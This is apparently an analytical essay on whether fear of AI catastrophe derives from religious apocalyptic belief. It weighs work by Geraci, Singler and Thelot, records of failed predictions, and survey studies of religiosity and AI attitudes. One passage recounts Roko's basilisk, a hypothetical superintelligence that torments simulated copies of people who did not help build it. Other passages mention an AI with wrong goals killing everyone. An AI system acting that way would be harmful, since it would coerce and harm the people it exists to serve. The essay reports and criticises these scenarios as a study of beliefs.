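| Feature | Example from the ancient texts | Example from Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
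| Alienation | In 4 Ezra, Jerusalem lies in ruins while its conquerors prosper | People learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think before they die |
| A divided universe | Good against evil | Mind against body, knowledge against ignorance |
| A new world | A new heaven and a new earth replace the old ones in Revelation | Intelligent machines and human minds share a virtual world |
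| New bodies | Paul tells the Corinthians that the dead will rise imperishable | People copy their minds into machines and live for ever as software |
| A guarantee | God will intervene in history | Evolution, continued by machines, will bring the new world about |

The likeness is close for Moravec and Kurzweil. It is also specific, since many people expect great things from technology without expecting a new body in a new world. But the list doesn't include judgement, which takes up much of Revelation. Neither writer requires people to be righteous before their minds are copied. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, treats price as a substitute for judgement, because only people who can afford the technology will get into the "Techno-Rapture". That is a complaint about inequality, though, since excluding people who can't pay doesn't judge them morally.

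A comparison of texts also depends on which texts the scholar picks. Geraci chose books whose authors were already promising immortality, so we can't infer from the likeness how many AI researchers think this way. For his book of the same name, *Apocalyptic AI*, he also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life, according to the publisher's description.

### What Singler found among believers

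Beth Singler, a researcher of digital religion at the University of Zurich, studied how people talk about these ideas among themselves. She calls her approach an anthropology of anxiety, which means recording where fear appears, what form it takes and what in the surrounding culture shapes it. She looks at two cases, one hopeful and one fearful.

The hopeful one was a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university in 2016. About 60 people came, most of them young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering. A speaker whom Singler calls E told them they had a duty to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel, and that technology could reset human moods to make people happier from birth. When someone raised *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content, E replied that happier people would be more active and more inclined to explore. Others talked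 about people who had escaped death and left Earth, perhaps no longer in human form. These ideas include both the new world and the new bodies that Geraci describes.

Her fearful case was a thought experiment on LessWrong. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare would have reason to punish anyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. It could punish even people who had died, by tormenting simulated copies of them. Because hearing the argument put a person at risk, the idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that was deadly to look at. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers.

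Fieldwork shows how believers react to the comparison. At the conference, Singler suggested that the society's search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, and the members strongly denied it. On LessWrong, some members made the comparison themselves. They recognised Pascal's wager in the basilisk, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is so terrible, and a few joked that they had first heard about the basilisk at Sunday school. These reactions make it hard to say that believers simply don't see the likeness.

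Singler thinks transhumanists draw on religious language "perhaps unconsciously". That may be true, but it is hard to test, because their denial wouldn't be evidence against it. Her sample is also small, and she mostly read LessWrong without taking part. The basilisk is also a poor example of the usual argument about AI catastrophe. It punishes people for failing to help build it, while the usual concern is that building such a machine could kill people whether they helped or not.

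Singler offers a non-religious explanation of the fear. The anthropologist Mary Douglas explained taboos about dirt as a reaction to "matter out of place", and Singler suggests that AI disturbs people because it looks like mind out of place. In October 2018, when Boston Dynamics released a video of a humanoid robot jumping over obstacles, frightened people on Twitter mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and none of the replies Singler quotes mentions the Bible.

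### An ending with no survivors

The comparison is weaker when the prediction is of disaster. In Jewish and Christian apocalypses, the old world ends so that a better one can begin, and believers expect to live in it. Human extinction would leave nobody to do so. In a book extract published by ThePrint, Geraci himself says that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" disaster films are more correctly "eschatological", because they show the end of times without the start of new ones. By that standard, a prediction that AI will kill everyone is not apocalyptic either. The basilisk closely resembles hell because it leaves someone to be punished.

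Thelot nevertheless fits the fear into a religious plot with six stages. The world is in a bad state, a prophet warns of a cataclysm, a time of trials follows, humanity's survival becomes uncertain, a higher power intervenes, and utopia arrives. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the trials, a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens everyone, and a few technologists prevent disaster by giving it the right goals.

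This plot combines a promise of freedom from the body, which comes from optimists like Kurzweil, with a threat, which comes from people like Yudkowsky. Some people do hold both views. Ben Landau-Taylor points out in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that Yudkowsky at first expected a superintelligence to exterminate humanity by default, but to create a permanent utopia if researchers got its goals exactly right first time. These outcomes are alternatives, so the cataclysm in Yudkowsky's version prevents paradise, whereas Thelot writes that in both narratives it is necessary for paradise to arrive. Yudkowsky's version also doesn't separate the righteous from the wicked, since everybody lives or dies together.

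The six stages are also loose enough to fit real disasters. In 1974 chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. A hole later appeared over Antarctica, governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer began to recover. These events fit all six stages: industrial corruption, prophets, a trial, a threat to life, rescue by a higher authority and a restored world. Thelot's own example of the rescue stage is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. If a plot fits both true and false warnings, finding it in a warning about AI doesn't show whether that warning is true.

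Singler draws the comparison without dismissing the danger. In a debate reported in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), she said the issue was how people choose to describe the risks, and asked why they keep imagining either salvation or annihilation. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, answered that religious-sounding language was no reason to dismiss the risks. His examples were AI in warfare, healthcare and education, which are good reasons to pay attention to AI but have little bearing on whether it will cause extinction.

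### What would show descent

Geraci sometimes claims that religious traditions helped cause hopes about AI, not just that the two are similar. The abstract of his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) says that hopes of copying minds into machines "borrow from" Jewish and Christian traditions, and in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he calls such beliefs the result of Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic thought. But people in many places dislike ageing and would like a body that lasts, so they could arrive at similar hopes independently.

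Scholars who study manuscripts face the same problem. Two copies of a text may agree because both scribes copied correctly, but if they share an odd mistake, one was probably copied from the other, or both from the same faulty original. The equivalent here would be a detail that the subject of AI doesn't call for, such as a thousand-year reign or a fixed number of the saved, which would be strong evidence of borrowing from religion. Fear of something much cleverer and stronger than us is weak evidence because people can think of it without scripture.

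Documents could also show transmission, if a writer said where an idea came from. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, drew openly on religion. The central metaphor of his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* is the golem, a creature of Jewish mysticism that sacred text brings to life, and Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* treats the golem as the real frame of his late thinking. But golem stories are about making life, and the apocalyptic terrors Wiener wrote about were those of nuclear war.

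The historian David Noble traced a longer line of descent, back to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Noble argued that Joachim's expectation of a coming spiritual age shaped how Europeans thought about technical progress. Others have matched the three ages to Kurzweil's six epochs of the universe, which run from physics and chemistry to the moment when the universe "wakes up". The match requires putting two epochs into each age, and with that much freedom many histories of progress could be made to fit. It also doesn't show that Joachim influenced Kurzweil, even indirectly.

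The best-documented source of the fear is science fiction. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, written for The Economist in 2023, Henry Farrell describes a religious schism between people who worship technological progress and people terrified of godlike machines. Yet he calls both "accidental by-products of science fiction". Vinge drew on computer science and fellow novelists for his 1993 essay, and his ideas deeply influenced Yudkowsky. Science fiction may have passed on something older. The *Terminator* films, for example, call the day the machines attack Judgment Day. But to show that the fear descends from Christianity, someone would need evidence that the novelists took the fear itself from scripture, and not only the name.

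### The Industrial Revolution as a test

If Christian expectation of the end of the world readily turns into fear of machines, that fear should have been widespread during the early Industrial Revolution. Europe and America were more Christian then than they are now, and new machines were spreading. Apocalyptic belief was also popular. In the United States, the Millerites expected Christ to return in 1844.

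Landau-Taylor looked for popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation and found none in the decades after about 1770. Even after the 1860s, when trains, electric light and mass production had changed daily life in the cities, the nearest thing was the "coal question", a worry that industry would collapse once the coal ran out. Intellectuals discussed it, but the public paid it almost no attention. The fear that technology would destroy civilisation became popular only after the First World War, when people had seen what industrial weapons could do and reasoned that later ones would do worse.

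His essay broadly surveys public argument without counting books or sermons, so someone may still find a panic it missed. The idea did appear earlier in fiction. In *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor destroys the mate he is making for his creature because their children might threaten the human species. But the idea's appearance in a novel doesn't show that the public expected it to happen.

If Landau-Taylor is roughly right, Christianity wasn't enough to produce the fear, even where apocalyptic religion and new technology coexisted. Someone who thinks the fear descends from Christianity can reply that it couldn't emerge until a technology was capable of ending the world. That is reasonable, but then the weapons explain why the fear began when it did, and Christianity explains at most the language people used to describe it.

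One of Landau-Taylor's own examples shows the difference. In a 1932 history of metals, T. A. Rickard wrote that civilisation might follow the Gadarene swine, the herd that rushes over a cliff in the Gospels, and he compared the warnings of history to the writing on the wall in the Book of Daniel. He was using these biblical images to express a fear of modern weapons, which had recently killed millions of people.

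Comparing countries would test more directly whether the fear comes from Christianity. If it does, people in Japan or India who have heard the same arguments and used the same AI systems should be less likely than Americans to have it. The comparison would need care, because they have also watched American films, which may have spread the same ideas.

### Two hundred failed predictions

Critics who see a resemblance to apocalyptic religion often go on to cite its record of failed predictions. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of the end of the world, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. All those whose dates have passed were wrong. Thelot concludes that AI warnings are so similar to these predictions that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Briggs (2022) raises a similar worry with effective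 altruists in *The AI messiah*. People have often said that a powerful being will soon arrive and transform the world, and anyone who simply trusted them would have been wrong every time. Geraci remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses.

The result of the comparison depends heavily on which predictions count. If a series of similar predictions has failed *n* times and never succeeded, and we know nothing else about it, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a probability of 1/(*n* + 2). For 200 failures, that is 1/202, or about 0.5%. Suppose instead that we count only predictions of technological catastrophe. Landau-Taylor discusses at least seven catastrophes that people have feared: modern war, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. If all seven count as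 failures, the formula gives 1/9, or about 11%. That is more than twenty times the first figure, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of predictions. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the danger from AI.

The larger class is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because many of the predictions in it come from people who made different calculations from the same few books of scripture. Their failures are good evidence against predicting the future that way, but little evidence against predictions based on how engineers train AI systems.

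The smaller class also has problems. The claim that nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter can't be counted as a failed prediction, because no such war has happened. Pollution did not make the world uninhabitable, but wealthy countries imposed controls in the 1970s, partly in response to warnings. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that bombers would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. They didn't, but they did devastate London, Dresden and Tokyo, so anyone who had dismissed his warning entirely would have badly underestimated the danger of bombing.

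Calendar time is also a bad guide. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a reply to an argument that we are unlikely to be living at a uniquely dangerous moment, uses the example of asteroids. They strike at much the same rate in every century, so the chance that the largest in 300,000 years of human history falls within a given 100-year life is about 0.03%. But the risk from dangers that people create depends on what they are able to build.

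Most statements about AI also don't predict that the end will come by a particular date. If a researcher gives catastrophe a 10% chance within ten years, surviving the decade won't show that the figure was wrong. Landau-Taylor finds this a little too convenient, since careful writers who describe only possible scenarios can never be proved wrong. He asks for a complete argument, including the step from "this could happen" to "this will happen soon", where he thinks most people making such predictions cheat. He also says that each prediction still has to be judged on its technical merits.

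The record does support the narrower conclusion that certainty among intelligent, sincere people is weak evidence that the end is near, because such people have often been certain of it before. This is a good reply to anyone who says we should fear AI because clever people do. A commenter on *The AI messiah* answered that people working on AI risk reason better than most millenarians because they invite criticism and check how well their confidence matches results. Perhaps they do, but members of most groups think they reason better than others, so outsiders will want to see the results of those checks.

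### Why nobody can look back on a correct prediction

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so every such prediction that people can look back on will have failed, whether the world is safe or very dangerous. Some philosophers say this biases any estimate based on the past, and they call the histories that nobody could survive to observe the "anthropic shadow".

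Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. A made-up example shows why one might agree. Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets. On 500 safe planets, warnings of extinction are always false, and on the other 500, each warning has a one-in-ten chance of being true. After ten warnings, all the safe planets survive, but only about 174 of the dangerous ones do (0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35). All 674 surviving planets have had ten false alarms, but 500 of them, or 74%, are safe, compared with half of the planets at the start. People who know only that they have survived ten warnings should therefore feel somewhat safer than before.

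Survivors can never see a correct prediction, but that doesn't mean they can learn nothing from having survived. This isn't obvious even to people who think about these things a lot. In a discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the blogger Scott Alexander said he had trouble understanding the argument. In any case, we can learn little about a new danger from false alarms about old ones.

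The excuse is also limited to predictions of events that would leave no witnesses. If Christ had returned in 1844, the Millerites would have seen it. Famine, the collapse of a civilisation and a permanent loss of control to AI would leave witnesses too. Most of the 200 predictions were of events that people could have seen, so their failure counts fully against the methods behind them.

### The comparison with climate warnings

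In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies argued that warnings about AI resemble Christian predictions of the apocalypse, while warnings about climate change do not. The student concluded that effective altruists should trust the climate warnings more and give climate change priority. The student was arguing against the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 10% from AI with the wrong goals and about 0.1% from climate change.

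The student was 95% sure of the resemblance but unsure how much it should reduce anyone's trust. Much of the essay is about the accuracy of earlier forecasts. One review covered 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly projected warming, and ten closely matched the amount. AI researchers, by contrast, had repeatedly promised too much. A British government report in 1973 described widespread disappointment with the field, and a Japanese project that cost $850 million ended in 1992 having achieved little.

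A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years replied that climate activism also has strong apocalyptic tendencies, which scholars have studied. This commenter also thought the essay compared unlike things. Many intermediate predictions about both the climate and the speed of AI progress have come true, but neither predicted apocalypse has happened. Another reader noted that forecasters had recently underestimated progress on AI tests. A third doubted that most climate scientists predict human extinction. If they don't, their good record is for a more modest claim.

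The student answered that the problem was the particular features AI predictions share with Christian ones, such as a virtual heaven and a single being that remakes the world, rather than their apocalyptic tone. But the virtual heaven is something Kurzweil hopes for, and someone can fear extinction without believing in it. Landau-Taylor is just as suspicious of prophecies, but puts global warming in the same series of imagined technological dooms as AI. If two critics look for the same pattern and classify the cases differently, the pattern is an unreliable basis for deciding which dangers to spend money on preventing.

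The evidence about forecasting is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with Christianity. A climate model that has correctly projected warming for decades deserves some trust about the next decade. Forecasts of a new danger can't have a record like that, which is a reason to be uncertain about its size. Another commenter pointed out that scientists proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before temperatures began to rise. The idea had no record of successful predictions then, so the way to judge it was to check the physics.

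## Testing whether religion, or its loss, leads people to expect AI catastrophe

If expecting AI catastrophe does for some people what religion does for others, the expectation should be related to their religious beliefs or lack of them. In the substitute-faith account, the people who expect catastrophe lack a religion, while in the rival end-times account they are believers who already expect God to end the world and see AI as part of how it ends.

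### AI in the place of God

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expressed the substitute-faith account in a tweet quoted by Christianity Today, writing that he sometimes thought much of the enthusiasm for artificial general intelligence was "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". Clark was talking about enthusiasm, so anyone who uses his remark to explain fear has to add that the same impulse can produce dread. He was also talking about people who grew up without religion rather than people who lost it.

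In Vox's *Silicon Valley's vision for AI*, the journalist Sigal Samuel argued at greater length that the excitement about superintelligent machines comes from "recycled religious ideas" that most secular technologists don't recognise as such. Samuel also discusses fear. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion*, technologists see their project as guaranteeing salvation if it goes well and bringing doom if it goes badly. But Samuel mostly explains where the ideas came from rather than what believers need.

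Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that humans evolved religious patterns of thought to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. Traditional believers calm that anxiety with old stories. People without religion may want to escape death just as much, and he thinks some of them have found a bigger story in technology.

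Epstein's examples fit hope better than fear. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future to worship a godhead based on AI. He closed it in 2021 and announced a revival in 2023, saying that a couple of thousand people were joining him. Epstein describes the church as organised around fear of an artificial divinity, but in the remarks he quotes, Levandowski looks forward to something that might "help us and guide us". Another of his examples, the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity were the same thing in his mind. Cannon still believes in God, so it is hard to say that he has replaced God with AI.

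A Blaze Media essay (2026) gave a conservative religious version of this explanation, calling the belief in AI catastrophe "The Evil God Delusion". The essayist argues that people who expect AI to wipe out humanity have stopped believing in a good God who would protect it but kept the idea of godlike power, which leaves them with an evil god that only they can stop. Any monotheist must reject this belief, the essayist says, because no evil god can exist. But the argument for AI catastrophe requires only a very capable machine with the wrong goals, not a god. The essayist also accepts that free will allows humans to destroy themselves, and anyone who accepts that can't rule out AI as the means on religious grounds alone.

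The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) describes the rise of "techno-religion" in Silicon Valley as counterintuitive, given what sociologists have assumed about religion and technology. But the rise is counterintuitive only if these beliefs really are religious.

At least one person has described such a substitution first-hand. The philosopher Émile P. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, left the faith and embraced transhumanism. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres acknowledges that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". This is good evidence about Torres, but it again concerns hope rather than the expectation of catastrophe.

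### Who should be worried on each account

Both accounts can be stated loosely enough to fit anybody. They become testable when someone says which groups should be more worried than which.

| Groups to compare | If AI is a substitute faith | If end-times belief feeds the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Non-religious people and similar religious people | The non-religious expect AI catastrophe more | The religious expect it more |
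| People who left a religion and people who never had one | Those who left expect it more, if losing a faith creates the need | No difference, since neither group believes |
| Religious people who think the end is near and other religious people | No difference | Those who think the end is near expect it more |

If people expect AI catastrophe simply because they heard the argument and found it convincing, none of these comparisons should show a difference once researchers account for who has heard it.

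Too few Americans lack a religion for the substitute-faith account to explain all of the 53% of US adults who told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, put the share of Americans with no religion at 10% in 2005 and say it doubled by 2020. If it is still 20% and all of them are among the worried, the other 33 percentage points, more than three-fifths of the worried, must be people with a religion. If the non-religious share has risen to 30%, religious people still make up at least 23 of the 53 points. A defender could reply that many Americans who name a religion get little from it. The defender may be right, but then the theory is about unmet needs, and testing it would mean measuring those needs instead of asking people their religion.

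End-times belief is common enough to account for more of the public's fear. A 2022 Pew Research Center report found that about four in ten U.S. adults believe humanity is living in the end times. Even if all of them thought AI likely to destroy humanity, about 13 of the 53 percentage points in YouGov's poll would remain unexplained. The real overlap could be much smaller, and it can't be measured from two separate polls.

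### How Americans of different faiths picture the end

In 2026 the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan published *End of world beliefs are common*, which comes closer to a test. They built a questionnaire from six pilot studies of 2,079 people in total. They then registered their hypothesis and analysis plan before surveying 1,409 US adults, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

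Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) reports that Billet's team randomly assigned each person to consider one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. People rated how severe the risk was, how much harm from it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the extreme actions included spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

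The 25-item questionnaire measures five facets of belief about the end of the world. Each facet was associated with a somewhat different response to risk.

| Facet | Question behind it | What tended to go with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the end come? | Seeing the risk as severe; supporting extreme action |
| Human cause | Will people bring it about? | Seeing the risk as severe |
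| Divine cause | Will God or another supernatural force bring it about? | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | How much can I influence it? | Tolerating more risk; supporting extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Will the end be a good thing? | Tolerating more risk; supporting extreme action |

Billet's team was puzzled by the last row, because one might expect people who welcome the end to let it come. The pattern remained after controlling for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

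Nearly a third of the sample believed the world would end in their lifetime. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to think that God would end it, and they also viewed the end more positively. Among the Christian groups, evangelicals thought it nearest. Muslims scored highest on average across the five facets. Non-religious people thought the end less near than the religious groups did, and they neither expected God to cause it nor thought it would be good. The groups differed much less on human responsibility. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports Billet's comment that religious and non-religious people alike saw humans as playing an important role in the fate of the species.

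This result counts against the broadest version of the substitute-faith account. If people who lack religion generally made up for it with belief in a secular apocalypse, they shouldn't be the group that thinks the end is furthest away. The result doesn't rule out a narrower version, in which only a small minority strongly needs a substitute, because an average can hide such a minority. If Billet's six groups were of equal size, each had about 235 people, and a random 235 non-religious Americans would include very few LessWrong readers.

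The end-times account fits the evidence only slightly better. People who thought the end was near tended to see current risks as more severe, as the account predicts. But those who believed that God would cause the end, the most clearly religious facet of end-times belief, tended to be less willing to act against those risks. People who campaign to halt AI development seem more like Billet's respondents who thought that humans would soon cause the end.

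UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that end-of-world beliefs generally declined with age, except among evangelicals and Muslims. According to StudyFinds, the decline appeared within most of the religious groups. Defenders of the substitute-faith account therefore can't explain it entirely by the fact that younger Americans are less religious than older ones.

### How far the survey bears on AI

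The five facets together explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought a risk was and 16% of the variation in how much of it they would tolerate, which is a respectable amount for a survey of attitudes. StudyFinds contrasts this with political conservatism, which explained less than 6% of the variation in the end-of-world beliefs themselves. Because the two figures measure different things, they don't show that apocalyptic belief matters more than politics. The models that included both offer better support for that claim, since end-of-world beliefs remained among the strongest predictors in them.

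Billet's team also controlled for neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset. The facets still predicted people's responses, so general nervousness doesn't explain the whole pattern. They were also distinct from pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death. That last result is a difficulty for Epstein, because if people imagine the end of the world mainly to manage their fear of dying, the two should be hard to tell apart. (Two things can be distinct and still be related, so the difficulty isn't fatal.)

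The survey provides little evidence about AI. About 280 people considered technological risks, and DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) lists disinformation alongside AI in that category, so someone who rated the category as severe may have been thinking of fake news. If the religious groups were of equal size, only about 47 people from each considered technological risks. With so few, the margin of error on a percentage is about 14 points either way, enough to hide a large difference between evangelicals and non-believers.

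People also meant different things by the end of the world. Billet told DW that some meant human extinction, others meant the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia, and others meant the destruction of the planet by something like a comet. Only some of these would count as catastrophes of the kind AI researchers are asked about.

The survey also can't show what causes what, because Billet's team could assign people to a category of risk but not to a belief about the end of the world. Someone who has read about AI and concluded that it may kill everyone by 2040 will report that the end is close and that humans will cause it, and will then rate technological risk as severe. Those answers fit the pattern in the table, even though this person's fear of AI came before their belief that the end is close.

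### Whether religious people take against AI

Other researchers have asked about AI directly, but mostly about whether people dislike it. *God or the Machine?* (2026) describes two surveys. The first measured religiosity and anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second measured how much 411 religious people in the United States saw AI as a threat. In both, more religious people had more negative attitudes toward AI.

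Samples of this size can detect very weak relationships. Among 1,021 people, a correlation of about 0.06 is statistically significant by the usual test but accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation between people. Among 411 people, the threshold is about 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Finding a link in both countries makes it more likely to be real, but statistical significance doesn't show that the link is strong.

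The American survey also tested three possible mediators, or steps by which religiosity might lead to a dislike of AI: progressive moral views, the belief that God created humans in his own image, and an aversion to "playing God". The results suggest that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature play some part. Someone who objects to AI on those grounds can think it is wrong to make it without expecting it to work very well, let alone to kill everyone. Anxiety about AI doesn't show that someone expects catastrophe either, because they may be anxious about their job or about a chatbot teaching their children.

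The second survey compared more devout people with less devout people and left out non-believers, on whom the substitute-faith account depends. Fel and Kozak (2025) included non-believers and found that they had the most varied and most intense feelings about AI, while Christians had moderate feelings that were slightly more positive than negative. The intensity could support the substitute-faith account, since people should feel strongly about something that has taken God's place. But a group that includes both AI enthusiasts and people frightened of AI would also be likely to have strong and varied feelings.

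*Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, summarises eight experiments by Keisha Cutright and Mustafa Karataş. People who were thinking about God were more willing to accept an AI's recommendations about films, financial products, dental treatment and romantic partners. These results can be reconciled with the surveys they seem to contradict, because a devout person may object to the idea of AI and still take its advice on a film. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) similarly suggests that wariness and openness coexist among religious people, citing the popularity of religious chatbots.

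None of these researchers asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction. At most, they show that devout people are a little more uneasy about AI in some settings. This gives the end-times account some initial support, but its proponents would still have to show that the unease comes from beliefs about the end of the world.

### Believers who rule out extinction

The fear of human extinction is hard to derive from Christian or Islamic teaching. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres (2017) points out that both religions teach that every person has an immortal soul and, on the usual interpretations, will spend eternity in heaven or hell, so people go on existing either way. Torres cites a 2009 survey in which Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee found that Christians "overwhelmingly do not believe that humans will become extinct". The survey didn't include Muslims, but Torres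 expects that they would answer similarly.

A believer could reason the same way about a permanent loss of control to machines. If God decides how history ends, no machine can rule forever. So someone who takes the doctrine seriously can fear a terrible time under AI but has a reason to reject AI catastrophe in the full sense. Torres mentions that some fringe Christians identify AI with the Antichrist, who is defeated in the usual story.

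Expecting the world to end soon is far more common than expecting human extinction. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41% of Americans and 58% of white evangelicals thought Jesus would probably or definitely return by 2050. In a 2012 poll, 83% of Muslims in Afghanistan and 68% in Turkey expected the Mahdi, the Islamic messiah of the end times, within their lifetime. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), two groups of Americans each gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that humanity would go extinct in the next 100 years. A third of Billet's sample thought the world would end within that time. The samples differ, but a gap this wide suggests that many people who expect the end of the world don't expect humanity to die out.

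People don't always answer polls according to doctrine, however. Some of the 62% of Americans who told YouGov that an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity must belong to religions that teach otherwise. They may have been thinking of the Last Judgement and chosen the closest answer, and respondents thinking of the Antichrist could have answered the question about AI just as loosely. The end-times account may therefore explain some of the public's poll answers about AI, even if few of those respondents would give a high p(doom) under a careful definition.

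Coleman and colleagues also ran the survey in China, where Christians are a small minority. Chinese respondents gave a median probability of extinction of 15%, three times the American figure. The difference could be due to chance, since only 143 Chinese and 185 Americans responded. The question also covered extinction from any cause, so the answers are only indirect evidence about AI. Still, if a Christian background made people more inclined to expect extinction, the American figure should have been higher.

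Research on climate change has run into similar difficulties. The evidence linking end-times belief to climate attitudes is mixed, according to *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of religion and climate worry. One reason is that some young evangelicals see the apocalypse as a renewal of the world, so a warning of destruction doesn't match what they expect.

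Secular people might also worry more because they don't believe in an afterlife, an explanation that doesn't require AI to stand in for God. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) reports five psychological studies that distinguish literal immortality from the symbolic kind, in which people live on through their children, their work or their country. Those who believed in literal immortality were more accepting of the end of the world. Extinction would destroy every form of symbolic immortality, so a person who hopes for nothing else has more to lose. This could explain why an atheist finds the prospect of extinction worse than a Christian does, but not why the atheist thinks it more probable.

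### Whether AI weakens religion

If a good survey found that non-religious people were more likely to expect AI catastrophe, believers in the substitute-faith account would say that the loss of religion had led to the fear. But Jackson and colleagues argue that automation, by which they mean robots and AI, makes people less religious, which is a reason to consider other orders of events.

Their explanation is that people may feel less need to pray about problems once reserved for God if they believe machines can solve them. People have long turned to gods and shamans to predict the weather, cure illness and get through hard times. Ordinary technology has done some of this for centuries, yet religion has survived. Jackson and colleagues think automation is different because people credit it with almost supernatural abilities. In a small supporting study, 76 business executives came away from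 a day-long seminar on AI more convinced that automation lets humans break the laws of nature.

The first of the main studies compared the number of industrial robots in 68 countries between 2006 and 2019 with the share of people who called religion an important part of their daily lives, based on answers from more than two million people. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots (one standard deviation above the average) and hardly changed in countries with few. The comparison allowed for wealth, population, mobile phones, access to electricity and attitudes to fertility and contraception. Those attitudes were much more strongly linked than robots to how religious a country was at any given time (roughly ten times as strongly in one model), but they didn't significantly predict how fast its religiosity fell.

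Countries can differ in ways that a comparison like this misses, so the other studies looked below the national level. One compared 110 American metropolitan areas, and another followed 69,021 New Zealanders for 11 years to see whether people whose jobs exposed them to AI were more likely to stop believing in God. A third looked at employees of an Indonesian organisation as it introduced AI. The fourth, an experiment, tested whether reading about automation reduced religious conviction more than reading about equally impressive science. Jackson and colleagues report that all four supported their view. The evidence is varied and better than usual for a claim about why societies become secular, but two of the five studies measured industrial robots, which have little in common with chatbots.

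The findings partly support the substitute-faith account, since people do seem to treat AI as a rival to God for certain tasks. But these tasks are practical, such as forecasting and healing, and Jackson and colleagues distinguish them from the meaning and moral guidance that people also get from religion. The substitute-faith account also requires the loss of religion to come first, whereas in Jackson and colleagues' account people encounter the machines first and lose some of their religion afterwards.

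Exposure to AI could then by itself produce a link between having no religion and worrying about AI catastrophe. Imagine 1,000 people who work with AI and 1,000 who don't. Of those who work with it, 80% have no religion, and 40% worry about AI catastrophe because they hear the arguments at work. Of the rest, 20% have no religion and 10% worry. Within each group, religious and non-religious people are equally likely to worry.

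| | No religion | Of whom worried | Religious | Of whom worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with AI | 800 | 320 | 200 | 80 |
| Don't work with AI | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 1,000 | 160 |

Overall, 34% of non-religious people worry, compared with 16% of religious people. A pollster who didn't ask about jobs would find that unbelievers worried more than twice as often, and could easily conclude that worry about AI was taking the place of religion. The invented figures exaggerate the effect, but there is some evidence for both of the links that produce it. Jackson and colleagues found that exposure to AI at work is associated with loss of belief, and YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction than people who never use them.

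### Atheism among rationalists and effective altruists

The substitute-faith account is most plausible in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where the fear is strongest. Epstein calls the members of LessWrong "almost entirely atheistic", though he gives no figure. If he is right, we can't learn much from LessWrong about whether atheism causes worry, because it has hardly any non-atheists to compare with the atheists.

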